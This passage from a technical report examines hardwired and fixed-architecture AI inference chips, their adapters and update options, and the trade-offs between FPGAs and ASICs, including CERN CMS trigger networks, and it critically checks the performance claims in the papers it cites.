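Taalas's schedule is also ambiguous. Bajic says the company can turn a new model into hardware in two months, while SiliconANGLE describes two months as the time to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. If SiliconANGLE is right, customers would also have to wait for the factory to make the chips.

### A simulated chip that is 5,555 times faster

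The full Hardwired-Neurons system would have 16 chips of 827 mm² each. The circuits that contain the weights take up 69% of each chip but use only 25% of its power, partly because GPT-oss 120B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 128 groups of weights called experts, and each token uses only four of them. The rest of the power goes to the on-chip cache, attention and other calculations, links between chips, and the interface to external memory.

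Most of the cache of a fully loaded system would have to go into external memory. Each token of text adds 36,864 numbers to the cache, given the model's 36 layers and eight sets of keys and values per layer. At 16 bits per number, 216 conversations of 2,000 tokens each would need about 32 GB, but the 16 chips together have about 5 GB of on-chip memory for the cache.

According to the paper, the system would produce 249,960 tokens per second, 5,555 times as many as NVIDIA's H100. Nobody has made the chip. The designers laid out its main circuits, checked that they could run at 1 GHz, and simulated the complete system. The bigger problem with the claim is the H100's figure of only 45 tokens per second. The paper describes this as a direct measurement, with settings tuned for the best throughput, but does not state how many conversations the GPU was handling.

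For each token, GPT-oss 120B uses only about 5 billion of its weights, which take up roughly 2.6 GB at 4 bits each. The H100 can read 3.35 TB per second from memory. The formula in the previous section therefore gives a limit of about 1,300 tokens per second for a single user, and batching can raise total throughput further. Real systems are slower than this limit, but 45 tokens per second is less than 4% of it.

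The new chip's figure of 249,960 tokens per second, by contrast, is the total for a fully loaded system. The system divides each of the model's 36 layers into six stages, for a total of 216, and each stage can work on a different conversation. One conversation therefore gets 249,960 ÷ 216, or about 1,157 tokens per second. A conversation running alone would not be much faster, because each token has to pass through all 216 stages before the next one can start.

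If the 45 tokens per second were for one conversation, the speedup for each user would be about 26 times rather than 5,555. The paper also gives 2,940 tokens per second for a Cerebras system, measured through a public cloud service. Customers of such a service normally see the speed of their own request rather than the machine's total output. If the Cerebras figure is the speed of one request, Cerebras would be about two and a half times faster for each user than the hardwired system.

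If the 45 tokens per second were instead the total for a busy GPU, something probably went wrong with the measurement.

The paper's energy and cost comparisons use the same figure for H100 throughput. The paper claims a 1,047-fold energy saving, which would fall to about 105-fold if the H100 produced ten times as many tokens for the same power. It also claims that the hardwired system would produce 8.57 times as many tokens per dollar, even with new weights every year. That advantage would disappear if each H100 produced about 390 tokens per second in total.

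A large energy saving is still plausible. The simulated system uses about 28 mJ per token when full. In the previous section's measurements, a B300 serving sixteen users took 347 mJ per token with a far smaller model, although the conversations were about eight times as long. Measuring the actual saving would require comparing a working chip with a well-utilized GPU on the same model and the same conversations.

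### Shifts and additions instead of multipliers

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* gives every weight its own circuit but makes the circuit simpler. Shifting a binary number's digits one place to the left doubles it, and shifting them one place to the right halves it. When the size of the shift never changes, the designer can connect each wire one or more places over, which requires no logic gates.

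To multiply by 0.375, for example, the circuit adds a quarter of the input to an eighth of it, so an input of 16 gives 4 + 2 = 6. To multiply by 7, it subtracts the input from eight times the input. This uses one subtraction instead of the two additions needed to sum four times, two times and one times the input. Each whole-number weight from 0 to 7 needs at most one addition or subtraction, and 0, 1, 2 and 4 need none.

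The paper estimates that a multiply-accumulate unit of this kind needs 243 logic gates and that a general 8-bit one needs 1,180, which would be 4.85 times as many. But elsewhere the paper gives 200 to 300 gates for a general 8-bit multiplier. If we take 250 and add the paper's 87 gates for adding up and storing the result, the general unit needs 337 gates, only about 1.4 times as many.

A test on an FPGA gave a result between these two. For one neuron with 64 inputs, the fixed version used 788 of the FPGA's small logic blocks, and the general version used 1,425, or 1.81 times as many.

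In a complete network, the advantage reversed. For a test network with 16,384 weights, the conventional version used 11,309 logic blocks, while the hardwired version needed 170,502, fifteen times as many. The conventional version could reuse the same multipliers for many weights, but the hardwired version needed a separate circuit for each one. The hardwired version should produce its answer in fewer steps, but it didn't fit on the FPGA because it needed more than three times the available logic blocks.

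The paper concludes that the method needs a custom chip. It estimates that a model with 1.1 billion weights would take about 16 times the logic of this FPGA, but scaling up the test result gives more than 200,000 times. The paper also fits the model into a 520 mm² chip, although at 243 gates per weight and four transistors per gate, the model would need about a trillion transistors. The chip's 28-nanometre process would have to be about 15 times as dense as the much newer 5-nanometre process in the Hardwired-Neurons paper.

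The paper's gate counts and chip sizes describe two different designs, because it calculates the area as if the weights were in compact read-only memory, with no separate circuit for each one. A chip with weights in read-only memory and shared arithmetic circuits could be much smaller, but it would not have the separate shift-and-add circuits that the paper proposes.

Fixed multipliers would also make the weights harder to replace. Multiplying by 7 takes a subtraction circuit that multiplying by 4 doesn't need, so a new set of weights would change the transistors as well as the wiring. The factory would probably need a nearly complete set of new masks.

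The proposed chip also has no rewritable memory for the KV cache. It sends keys and values to the host computer, which calculates attention and returns the result for each layer. The hardwired part would take about 64 microseconds per token, but attention would take an ordinary laptop processor 50 to 100 milliseconds. By the paper's estimate, the system would therefore produce only 10 to 20 tokens per second in practice, and the chip would be idle for nearly all of that time.

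### Taalas after the sale

AMD has completed its purchase of Taalas but has not published the price, according to *AMD-Aktie* (2026), so AMD has not confirmed the figure in other press reports. It also has not announced which products will use the technology or when they will go on sale (*AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas*, 2026).

In July 2026, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that no single type of chip suits every job but that GPUs would keep most of the market because they are flexible, according to *AMD macht ernst*.

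Taalas's own products seem to be behind the schedule Bajic gave in February. He expected a second model, a medium-sized one trained to reason through problems, to reach the company's laboratory in spring and its online service soon afterwards. In August, *AMD macht ernst* still described the Llama chip as Taalas's existing chip. It is unclear whether the second model has run in the laboratory since then.

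Bajic planned to put a frontier model (one of the most capable available) on the second-generation HC2 chip and have it in service by winter. SiliconANGLE reports that the HC2 is for models of about 20 billion weights. The largest current models have around a trillion, so one of them would need about 50 HC2 chips. Taalas has not yet shown that its approach works across several chips, and the links between them would add delay.

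### Computing in glass

All three designs still calculate with digital circuits. Wright and colleagues propose Physical Foundation Models, which would instead calculate with the physics of a material such as glass. Lasers would send in pulses of light that encode the input, the glass would change how the light spreads and combines, and detectors at the far end would read the answer. The pulses would have to be intense enough for the glass to respond nonlinearly, because a linear block could do no more than a single layer of multiplication and addition.

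Each weight would take up about a cubic micrometre, so a trillion of them would fit into a rod a metre long and a millimetre across. Wright and colleagues estimate that one pass through the model would use about 100 microjoules, compared with 1 joule on GPUs. Most of the energy would go into creating and detecting the light. A model with a thousand times as many weights would need only about ten times as much energy.

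They describe these as physics calculations rather than engineering designs, and say that their figures for the surrounding equipment are probably off by more than a factor of ten. They also tried to estimate figures for electronic versions, but the results for grids of fixed resistors depended so heavily on the assumptions that they left those results out of their comparison.

The estimated 10,000-fold saving for glass is relative to programmable GPUs. Wright and colleagues leave the comparison with hardwired digital chips to future work, so it is unclear how much of the saving would come from the glass and how much from fixing the weights, which a chip like the HC1 also does.

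## What can still be changed once a chip is fixed?

The owner of a Taalas HC1 cannot change the 8 billion weights of its Llama model, but can still influence the model's answers by changing its input text or using an adapter. A chip that fixes only the architecture also accepts a completely new set of weights. If these changes are not enough, the manufacturer can do a re-spin, a new manufacturing run that changes part of the chip's design.

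Suppose a bank runs its customer assistant on a fixed chip. These are its options, from weakest to strongest:

| Means of change | What the bank replaces | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | Written instructions | Answer in French |
| Documents supplied at run time | Text for the model to consult | Quote this week's mortgage rates |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights | Fill in the bank's complaint form correctly |
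| New weights on a fixed-architecture chip | All the weights | Handle a language the old model knew badly |
| Re-spin | The chip itself | Move a hardwired assistant to a newer model |

### Prompts and documents

A prompt changes the model's input but not its calculation, so it can only draw on abilities the model already has. For example, an instruction to answer in French works if the training data contained enough French. Wright and colleagues expect that fixed hardware will need programmable hardware beside it to direct it towards particular tasks.

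Documents can supply facts that the weights lack. For a bank's customer assistant, a program can search the bank's files for passages relevant to a question and add them to the prompt. The assistant can then quote this week's mortgage rate even if its weights are years old, and the bank can correct a wrong rate by editing one file. But the model still has to find the right figure in the passage and apply it correctly, and adding documents doesn't improve that skill.

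Prompts and documents both take up space in the KV cache, and a chip with no external memory has little of that space. Taalas's online service holds at most 6,144 tokens, according to Manohararajah and Thangarasa, who tested it. In *ROMA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a chip for phones, robots and similar devices that would read 4,000 tokens in about 0.14 seconds but would have room for only about that many. The bank could give such a chip a few pages of policy, but not the whole rulebook.

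### How an adapter works

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by several large grids of weights, or matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much smaller ones, so that the layer behaves as if its weights were:

W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. In a rank-16 adapter, A is 16 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 16, so together they contain 131,072 changeable numbers, or 0.78% as many as W.

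The saving comes from restricting what the adapter can do. A reduces the layer's 4,096 inputs to 16 numbers, and B turns those 16 into corrections to the 4,096 outputs, so the corrections can depend on only 16 features of the input.

Suppose a layer has four inputs, four outputs and an adapter of rank 1. If the input is (2, 1, 0, 3) and A is (1, 0, 0, 1), A gives 2 + 3 = 5. If B is (0, 0.1, 0, −0.2), the adapter multiplies B by 5 and adds the result, (0, 0.5, 0, −1), to W's output. The adapter has eight changeable numbers, compared with the sixteen numbers in W.

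On a GPU, an operator can add BA to W once, then run the merged model at its normal speed. A chip with read-only weights can't do this, so *TOM* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another proposed chip of this kind, computes Wx for an input x, then B(Ax), and adds the results. The extra arithmetic is small. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, raising the rank from 16 to 64 increased the time to read a prompt by less than 5%.

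The bank would train its adapter on ordinary GPUs, using a copy of the model. That copy should have the same rounded weights as the chip, or the adapter will learn to correct the wrong errors. The HC1's rounding errors may be large. Manohararajah and Thangarasa compared the service's word choices with those of 35 quantised versions of the same Llama model. They estimate that Taalas's version predicts text 14.6% worse than the 16-bit original, which would put it at about the level of a good model with 1.7 billion weights. They work for a competitor and had to infer the figure. Bajic gives no results for adapters on the HC1, so it is unclear how much of the loss an adapter could recover.

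### What adapters can and cannot teach

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared adapters with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. The researchers taught models programming and mathematics, either by continuing their training on billions of tokens of text or by training them on example tasks with answers. Adapters and full fine-tuning can both damage what a model knew before, so the researchers also tested the models' earlier abilities.

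After training on 20 billion tokens of programming text, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.545 on those earlier abilities and a model with a rank-256 adapter scored 0.617. After training on example programming tasks, the scores were 0.414 for full fine-tuning and 0.509 for a rank-64 adapter. After training on mathematics, the two methods scored about the same, with 0.613 for full fine-tuning on 16 billion tokens and 0.616 for a rank-256 adapter on 20 billion. The adapters also learned less of the new material.

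*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that had learned the new task equally well and found that adapters still forgot less, so they didn't forget less only because they had learned less. The exception was when the researchers trained adapters for RoBERTa, a small language model, in very large steps. Those adapters forgot more than full fine-tuning did.

An adapter can still make a model substantially worse at earlier tasks while improving it on a new one, as an ordinary adapter did in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025). Adding a penalty for changes likely to disturb earlier knowledge recovered about four percentage points of the lost performance. Stronger penalties protected more of that knowledge but made the model learn more slowly or learn less.

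Forgetting matters less when the original weights are read-only, because removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. The bank could load an adapter for complaint forms and remove it for general questions.

In *BitROM*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested adapters on models suited to read-only memory. They used versions of the open Falcon3 models with ternary weights, meaning each weight is −1, 0 or 1. Their rank-16 adapters increased the number of weights by 0.22 to 0.30%. One test was SQuAD, in which a model answers questions about a passage it is given.

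| Falcon3-7B | Without adapter | With adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD answers that match the expected words exactly | 3.80% | 12.13% |
| SQuAD score for overlap with the expected words | 32.52 | 40.84 |
| Error in predicting ordinary text (perplexity, lower is better) | 15.10 | 14.84 |

With the adapter, the share of questions the model answered exactly as expected tripled, but only to about one in eight. General text prediction barely changed. A likely explanation is that the adapter mainly taught the model the expected form of answer, such as a short phrase instead of a sentence. SQuAD provides a passage containing the facts needed for each answer, so the gain is weak evidence about whether an adapter can store new facts.

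This fits the usual division of work, in which adapters change a model's style or teach it a task and documents supply facts. Of these experiments, the training on billions of tokens of programming text comes closest to adding knowledge. It used adapters of up to rank 256, which for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix hold 12.5% as many numbers as the matrix. An adapter that size is sixteen times as large as the rank-16 adapter and would take up a lot of rewritable memory. Keeping mortgage rates in documents also makes them easier for the bank to correct, because it can find and change a rate in a file, while an adapter would spread that rate across thousands of numbers.

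### Chips that combine read-only weights with adapters

ROMA stores the base model in 1.86 GB of read-only memory, enough for a Llama model with 3 billion weights at 4 bits each or 8 billion at 2 bits. It has another 288 MB of SRAM for the adapter and the KV cache. Wang and colleagues designed the circuits and estimated their size with standard chip-design software, but have not built the chip.

The adapter and the conversation share the same memory, so a larger adapter leaves less room for conversation. With a rank-16 adapter, the 3-billion-weight model would have room for 736 tokens in 64 MB of SRAM and 3,808 in 256 MB. These figures imply that each token takes about 64 KB and the adapter about 18 MB. A rank-64 adapter would then need about 72 MB, which explains why Wang and colleagues found that a chip with 64 MB could not hold any conversation at that rank. With the full 288 MB, moving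 from rank 16 to rank 64 would shorten the longest possible conversation by about 860 tokens.

Rewritable memory takes up far more space per megabyte than read-only memory. TOM, which Guan and colleagues designed for a model with 2 billion ternary weights, has 37.5 MB of SRAM and 499 MB of read-only memory. The SRAM provides 7% of the capacity but takes up 24% of the 56.9 mm² chip. Read-only memory takes up 58%, and the remaining 18% is for arithmetic. The SRAM can hold a conversation of only 1,024 tokens, or fewer if the adapter needs some of that space. Guan and colleagues put ROMA's read-only memory at roughly 300 mm², or 60% of the chip, leaving 40% for the SRAM and most of the other circuits.

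The designer also has to decide where adapters can act. Each layer of a Falcon3 model has seven weight matrices, four for attention (query, key, value and output) and three for the step that follows it (gate, up and down). BitROM has a small multiplying unit for its adapters, and Zhang and colleagues attach them only to the value, output and down matrices. In their tests, adapters on the other four matrices had more parameters but raised exact matches on SQuAD only from 3.80% to 3.87%.

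A designer who built adapter circuits for the wrong matrices could not move those circuits after manufacture. TOM runs its adapters on the same arithmetic circuits as the base model, so the owner can choose which matrices to adapt after the chip is made.

*Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot chip that reverses the usual split and leaves most of the weights changeable. The chip stores 29 of the down matrices of the language model Qwen3-8B in read-only memory. These contain about 18% of the model's weights, and the rest stay in ordinary external memory. The read-only part shortens the time per token by 22%, and better scheduling brings the total reduction to 36%.

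That is modest next to the gains promised for fully hardwired designs, but the owner keeps about 6.5 billion changeable weights. The robot still couldn't necessarily run the next version of Qwen, because a new release would normally change the down matrices too. The owner would have to retrain the other 82% of the weights to work with the old down matrices.

*CHIPSMORE* (2026) describes a less permanent design that stores the base model in resistive memory and the adapters in SRAM. Resistive memory retains its contents without power, while SRAM is faster to rewrite. The owner would normally leave the base weights alone, but could in principle reprogram them.

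### A chip for one architecture

Manohararajah and Thangarasa searched for the model and the chip design together for their fixed-architecture chip. Engineers usually start with one and fit the other to it.

They first laid out 304 circuits in a 5-nanometre-class process and simulated each one gate by gate. They then used the results to estimate the speed and energy use of complete designs, each combining a model architecture with a chip to run it. They measured a model's quality in bits per byte, which is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so a lower figure means better predictions.

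Manohararajah and Thangarasa limited their main design to 125 watts and 575 mm². The chip had to store a 16,000-token conversation for every user, and its model had to predict text as well as Qwen3-1.7B, the small model used in the earlier measurements. Of the 522,675 designs they searched, 322,941 met the power and area limits. Only 313 of those were unbeaten on the combination of quality and energy-delay product (energy multiplied by delay). From these, they chose the design with the lowest energy-delay product that met the quality requirement.

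The chosen chip would cover 526 mm² and serve twelve users at almost 20,000 tokens per second each. Comparing it with a second chip, designed for the unchanged Qwen3-1.7B, shows how much the new architecture contributes.

| Chip and model | Users | Time per token for each user | Energy per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B300, Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 2.15 ms | 994 mJ |
| Exstill design, Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 0.057 ms | 3.0 mJ |
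| B300, Qwen3-1.7B | 12 | 5.35 ms | 361 mJ |
| Exstill design, new architecture | 12 | 0.050 ms | 0.52 mJ |

With twelve users, the new chip would generate each user's tokens about 110 times faster than the B300 and use about 690 times less energy. The B300 figures are measurements, but the figures for the Exstill designs are estimates for chips that nobody has made. Both sets of figures leave out the time and energy needed to read the prompt.

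The twelve-user comparison changes the model as well as the chip. Reading the users' KV caches takes about half of the B300's 5.35 ms, and the new architecture needs a much smaller cache to fit twelve conversations on one chip. A GPU running that architecture would be faster too. Manohararajah and Thangarasa's measurements suggest that about 1.8 ms of each step does not depend on the number of users. If the new cache were small enough to ignore, the B300 would take about that long, and the chip's speed lead would fall from 110-fold to about 36-fold. When both chips run the same model for one user, the lead is about 38-fold in speed and 330-fold in energy. Manohararajah and Thangarasa expect better GPU software to halve such ratios.

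The operator would load the weights once into memory next to the arithmetic circuits, where they would stay until the next update. All twelve users share one set of weights, so each chip does one job at a time. Switching jobs could be quick, since a link carrying 10 GB per second would transfer 1.7 billion 8-bit weights in about 0.2 seconds. However, the chip would have to discard or reprocess its current conversations, because their KV caches would come from the old weights.

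Exstill does not disclose how the chip stores all this, and ordinary SRAM seems too bulky. A 575 mm² chip made entirely of SRAM as dense as TOM's would hold about 1.6 GB. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that moving from 7 to 5 nanometres would improve SRAM density by about 13%, which would raise this to 1.8 GB. But the unchanged Qwen3-1.7B has about 2 GB of weights, and a 16,000-token conversation needs another 0.9 GB even at 8 bits per number. Exstill must have either a much denser rewritable memory or a more compact way to store the model. Until it explains which, readers have good reason to doubt the estimates.

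### When the architecture changes

New weights fit a fixed-architecture chip only if they come from a network of the same shape, and models of similar size often have different shapes. Song and colleagues list two models with about 7 billion weights. Mistral-7B has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers passing between them, while Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with 3,584. A chip built for one could not run the other. Exstill needs a second design, measuring 746 mm², even for the 4-billion-weight version of its own architecture.

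The move to mixture-of-experts models, such as GPT-oss 120B, is a larger change. These models score their groups of weights for each token and use only the highest-scoring groups, while an ordinary, or dense, model uses all its weights for every token. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite MobileMoE, which applies the idea to phones. A chip with circuits only for a dense model can't score the groups or send a token to the chosen ones, so it couldn't run a mixture-of-experts model even if new weights were loaded. Exstill has not published its architecture, so it is unclear which kind of model its chip would support.

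The owner of a dense chip could still benefit indirectly through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The larger model can have a completely different architecture. Manohararajah and Thangarasa use distillation to train models for their chip. They found that ordinary distillation was not enough to make one architecture competitive at all four of their chosen jobs, so they added training specific to each job. A fixed architecture can therefore keep gaining some of the abilities of newer models, but its size and structure limit how much it can gain.

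### A new chip

A re-spin can replace every weight in a hardwired model, but it doesn't change chips already in use. For the HC1, it requires changing only two layers. *Ankhdjet* (2026) presents an open-source program that automates part of this work by converting a published ternary model into the pattern of connections that stores its weights. Its developers have submitted a test circuit for manufacture.

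TOM would be harder to update. Guan and colleagues save space by turning the weights into logic gates and leaving out the gates for bits that are zero. A different model would need different gates, so a re-spin would probably have to change the transistors as well as the wiring. Guan and colleagues still expect to replace the base model about once a year and to use adapters in between. Wang and colleagues, who propose a similar design, ROMA, expect base models to last for years because further training now brings only small improvements.

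## When is an FPGA the better choice?

An FPGA's owner can replace the whole circuit, including the model's architecture, without a re-spin, even when the chip is already in use. But the circuit is larger, slower and less efficient than the same design in an ASIC.

### How an FPGA works

Most of an FPGA consists of small lookup tables and the wiring between them. A lookup table is a tiny memory that stores an output for every combination of its inputs. One with three inputs stores eight bits, and changing those bits turns it into a different logic circuit:

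| Inputs | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output if the table detects at least two 1s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output if the table detects at least one 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The tables in current FPGAs commonly have six inputs and store 64 bits. Flip-flops beside them each hold one bit until the next tick of the chip's clock. Wires run between the tables, and electronic switches, each with its own memory bits, determine which wires connect.

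FPGAs also contain some fixed circuits, mainly multipliers and blocks of memory. A multiplier made from lookup tables takes up a lot of space, so manufacturers build in ready-made ones. The owner can choose what to connect to these circuits but can't change what they do.

The configuration file specifies the contents of every lookup table and the setting of every switch. Most FPGAs keep this information in SRAM, which loses its contents without power, so the chip reloads the file each time it starts. The owner can install a new circuit by replacing the file.

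Many FPGAs support partial reconfiguration, which replaces the circuit in one region while the rest of the chip keeps running. A factory camera could switch from one inspection network to another without interrupting the circuits that receive the video. The designer has to reserve the region in advance, and any new network has to fit inside it.

### Turning a neural network into a circuit

*Fast inference of deep neural networks in FPGAs for particle physics* (2018) introduced hls4ml, a free tool that physicists developed to run neural networks in less than a microsecond. It converts a trained network into code that describes each layer as hardware. The FPGA manufacturer's design software then converts this code into lookup tables, places them on the chip, works out the wiring and produces the configuration file. According to *Applications and Techniques for Fast Machine Learning in Science*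 (2021), hls4ml can also produce designs for ASICs.

The designer chooses how much of the network to calculate at once. A layer with 64 inputs and 32 outputs needs 2,048 multiplications. With 2,048 multipliers, the chip can do them all in one step. With 256, it needs eight steps but takes up about an eighth of the space.

The designer has a similar choice about where to put the weights. If they are in the FPGA's memory blocks, the owner can overwrite them as easily as on a fixed-architecture chip. If they are constants in the logic, each multiplier can be simpler, but changing a weight means running the design software again, which can take hours for a large circuit.

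Using fewer bits also saves chip area. *A reconfigurable neural network ASIC for detector front-end data compression* (Di Guglielmo, Fahim and colleagues, 2021) cites a test on a particle-physics task in which a network needed at least 14 bits to maintain performance when its weights were rounded after training, but 6 bits were enough when they were rounded during training. The paper estimates that the 14-bit version would take up more than four times as much area on an ASIC as the 6-bit version.

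Designers can also train a network whose neurons fit in lookup tables. If each neuron has three inputs of two bits each, its inputs have only 64 possible combinations, so the designer can calculate the neuron's output for each one and store the results. Each bit of output takes one six-input table, and the chip does no multiplication.

This works only if every neuron has very few inputs. Ten two-bit inputs have about a million possible combinations, and a typical neuron in a language model has thousands of inputs. The method therefore suits small, fast networks.

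*LUT-LLM* (2025) applies a related idea to a language model. It replaces each short group of numbers with the closest match from a limited list, so the designers can multiply the lists' entries together in advance and store the results in memory. The chip then looks up many of the products instead of calculating them, which cuts the number of arithmetic operations to a quarter.

### What reconfigurability costs

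In *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, Kuon and Rose (2007) implemented the same set of circuits on both kinds of chip, each made with a 90-nanometre process. The table shows how many times larger and slower the FPGA versions were on average, and how many times more power they used.

| What the circuit used on the FPGA | Area | Delay | Dynamic power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup tables and flip-flops only | 35 | 3.4 | 14 |
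| Also built-in multipliers | 25 | 3.5 | 12 |
| Also built-in memory | 33 | 3.5 | 14 |
| Also both | 18 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

Dynamic power is the power a circuit uses when its signals change. The delays are for the fastest FPGAs of that model. Kuon and Rose consider a comparison with the slowest ones fairer, and there the delay gap for plain logic was a factor of 4.6.

Wiring is the main reason FPGAs take up more area than ASICs. In a model of another FPGA, Kuon and Rose found that lookup tables and flip-flops took up only 3.4% of the space. Nearly all the rest made the connections programmable, and that alone would make an FPGA about 29 times as large as an ASIC.

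Built-in blocks narrow the gap because they are close to being small ASICs. Kuon and Rose estimate that a design using every block on the chip would take up only 4.7 times the area of an ASIC. They calculated this figure by assuming that large memory blocks are as compact as an ASIC's and that the other built-in blocks are twice the size of their ASIC equivalents.

Neural networks use a lot of multiplication and memory, so the gap between FPGAs and ASICs should be nearer the lower end for them. But these measurements are almost twenty years old and don't include modern AI workloads. To get an up-to-date figure, someone would need to build the same AI accelerator as an FPGA design and as an ASIC, in similar manufacturing processes.

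An FPGA can still use less energy than a GPU because arithmetic accounts for very little of the GPU's total, only 0.89 of the 994 mJ per token in the single-user B300 test. Even if an FPGA used 14 times as much energy for arithmetic, that would be only about 12 mJ per token. This rough calculation leaves out the FPGA's memory access, but that could use about 980 mJ per token before the FPGA's total reached the GPU's.

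The design determines how much of this potential an FPGA achieves. Xu and colleagues point out that passing data directly from one circuit to the next avoids storing intermediate results in external memory. A poor design can waste the advantage by leaving some circuits idle or moving data unnecessarily.

### Choosing which collisions to keep

At CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, the Large Hadron Collider makes particles collide 40 million times a second inside a detector called CMS. A system called the level-1 trigger, which runs on FPGAs, has a few microseconds to decide whether to keep the data from each collision. Physicists can't recover the data it rejects.

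Since 2024, two of its algorithms have been neural networks that look for unusual collisions (Vami, 2026, *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*). Both are based on the autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. A network trained on ordinary collisions usually reconstructs an unusual one badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests the collision is worth keeping.

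The first network, AXOL1TL, works with particles and other objects that earlier parts of the trigger have identified. According to *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024), its inputs describe ten jets (sprays of particles), four electrons or photons, four muons and the missing energy. To save time, it runs only the compressing half of the autoencoder, which outputs eight numbers. The anomaly score is the sum of their squares.

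The second, CICADA, takes as input raw energy measurements from 252 regions of the detector, arranged like an 18-by-14 image. Its full autoencoder would be too slow, so the physicists trained a much smaller network to predict the autoencoder's error.

AXOL1TL takes 50 nanoseconds to process a collision and uses 2.1% of the FPGA's lookup tables, according to *Testing a Neural Network for Anomaly Detection in the CMS Global Trigger* (2023). It uses none of the built-in multipliers or memory blocks, so its weights are almost certainly constants in the logic. Collisions arrive every 25 nanoseconds, so the circuit has to start on each one before it has finished the previous one.

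A GPU would have difficulty meeting this schedule. It works most efficiently on large batches, but just waiting for 100 collisions would take 2.5 microseconds, which is most or all of the time available. An ASIC would be fast enough, but CMS needs only a few of these circuits, and physicists keep improving them.

AXOL1TL may already have changed substantially. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) describes a current version that places an eight-layer network in front of the autoencoder and runs both halves of the autoencoder to calculate the full reconstruction error. Vami still describes a version that runs only the first half. If the newer design is in use, the physicists could have installed it as a new configuration file, whereas an ASIC built for the original network could not have run it.

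The two networks selected more than four billion collisions during 2024. Collisions that only the networks would have kept made up less than 1% of the trigger's total output. Known particles such as the Z boson show up clearly in the AXOL1TL data, which suggests the network selects real physical events rather than noise. Vami notes that this is not yet a search for new particles, so it is too early to say whether the networks will help find any. ATLAS, the other large general-purpose experiment at the LHC, is developing a similar trigger called GELATO.

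### The chip inside the detector

CMS chose an ASIC for a different neural network, which will compress data inside the detector before sending it to the trigger. The network is part of ECON-T, a chip for a new instrument that measures particle energies. CMS is building the instrument for an upgrade of the collider.

Each sensor module produces 48 readings of 7 bits for every collision, or 336 bits. At 40 million collisions a second, one module produces about 13.4 gigabits per second, and the sensors cover more than 600 square metres in total. ECON-T has to reduce the 336 bits to between 48 and 144, depending on the capacity of the module's data links.

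Di Guglielmo and colleagues designed a two-layer network with 2,288 weights of 6 bits each. The first layer detects local patterns in the sensor readings, and the second combines the results into 16 numbers of 9 bits each, or 144 bits in total. The weights can be reloaded, but the architecture is permanent.

Three constraints ruled out an FPGA:

- **Latency.** The chip has to accept a new set of readings every 25 nanoseconds and finish each one within 50. As AXOL1TL shows, a good FPGA can do this too, so latency alone did not decide the matter.
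- **Power.** The network may use less than 100 milliwatts, and the simulated design uses 95. With Kuon and Rose's average gap for plain logic, an FPGA version would use about 1.3 watts in each of thousands of modules, and the detector would have to remove all of that heat.
- **Radiation.** The designers expect the chip to receive a total of 200 million rad, when a dose of about 500 is often fatal to a person. Radiation can also flip individual bits in memory. In an ordinary FPGA, this can change the configuration and therefore the circuit itself. In the ASIC, it can corrupt the data or a weight but can't rewire the chip.

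The trigger's FPGAs are away from the detector, in a place with much less radiation and more power and cooling, so CMS can keep that part fully changeable.

The reloadable weights recover much of the flexibility that the ASIC gives up. Physicists can use different weights in different parts of the detector, retrain the network if a sensor becomes noisy or the number of simultaneous collisions rises, and adopt better training methods. For example, Di Guglielmo and colleagues judged the network by how far energy would have to move to turn the reconstructed pattern into the original, but they could not train it directly on this measure. *Differentiable Earth Mover's Distance for Data Compression at the High-Luminosity LHC* (2023) proposed a version that could be used for training. The chip already existed by then, but it could still load weights trained in the new way.

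ECON-T also contains three conventional compression methods, such as sending only the highest readings. If the network turned out to work badly, the operators could use one of those instead.

The design uses 2.4 nanojoules for each set of readings, or about 540 femtojoules for each of the network's 4,448 multiply-accumulates, including the energy used by the rest of the circuit. The arithmetic circuit in the B300 comparison used 246 femtojoules for the multiply-accumulate alone, in a far newer process, although it handled 8-bit numbers. A chip can apparently keep its weights reloadable without much overhead when the model is small enough to fit beside the arithmetic circuits.

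The published power and energy figures come from simulation. *Smart sensors using artificial intelligence for on-detector electronics and ASICs* (2022) reported that the chip had been fabricated and was being tested.

### FPGAs in data centres

Microsoft was an early large-scale user of FPGAs for AI. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes its Project Brainwave, which ran neural networks for Bing search and the Azure cloud service. Brainwave divided a neural network among several FPGAs and let other servers send requests to them over the data centre's network. FPGAs suit search because users are waiting for results, which leaves little time to collect requests into a batch, and because a search company changes its models often.

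Microsoft has since developed its own ASICs, called Maia. Tom's Hardware's *Positron AI says its Atlas accelerator beats Nvidia H200 on inference* lists Microsoft with Google and Meta as companies developing inference chips to limit their power use. A company with Microsoft's volume can spread an ASIC's one-time cost over very many chips, so it has less reason to accept an FPGA's larger and less efficient circuits.

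Language models are harder to run on an FPGA than the networks in CMS, because their weights don't fit on the chip. An FPGA has to read the weights from external memory for every token, as a GPU does, but usually with less memory bandwidth. But the designer can match the FPGA's circuit to the model's sequence of operations and avoid much of the GPU's scheduling overhead.

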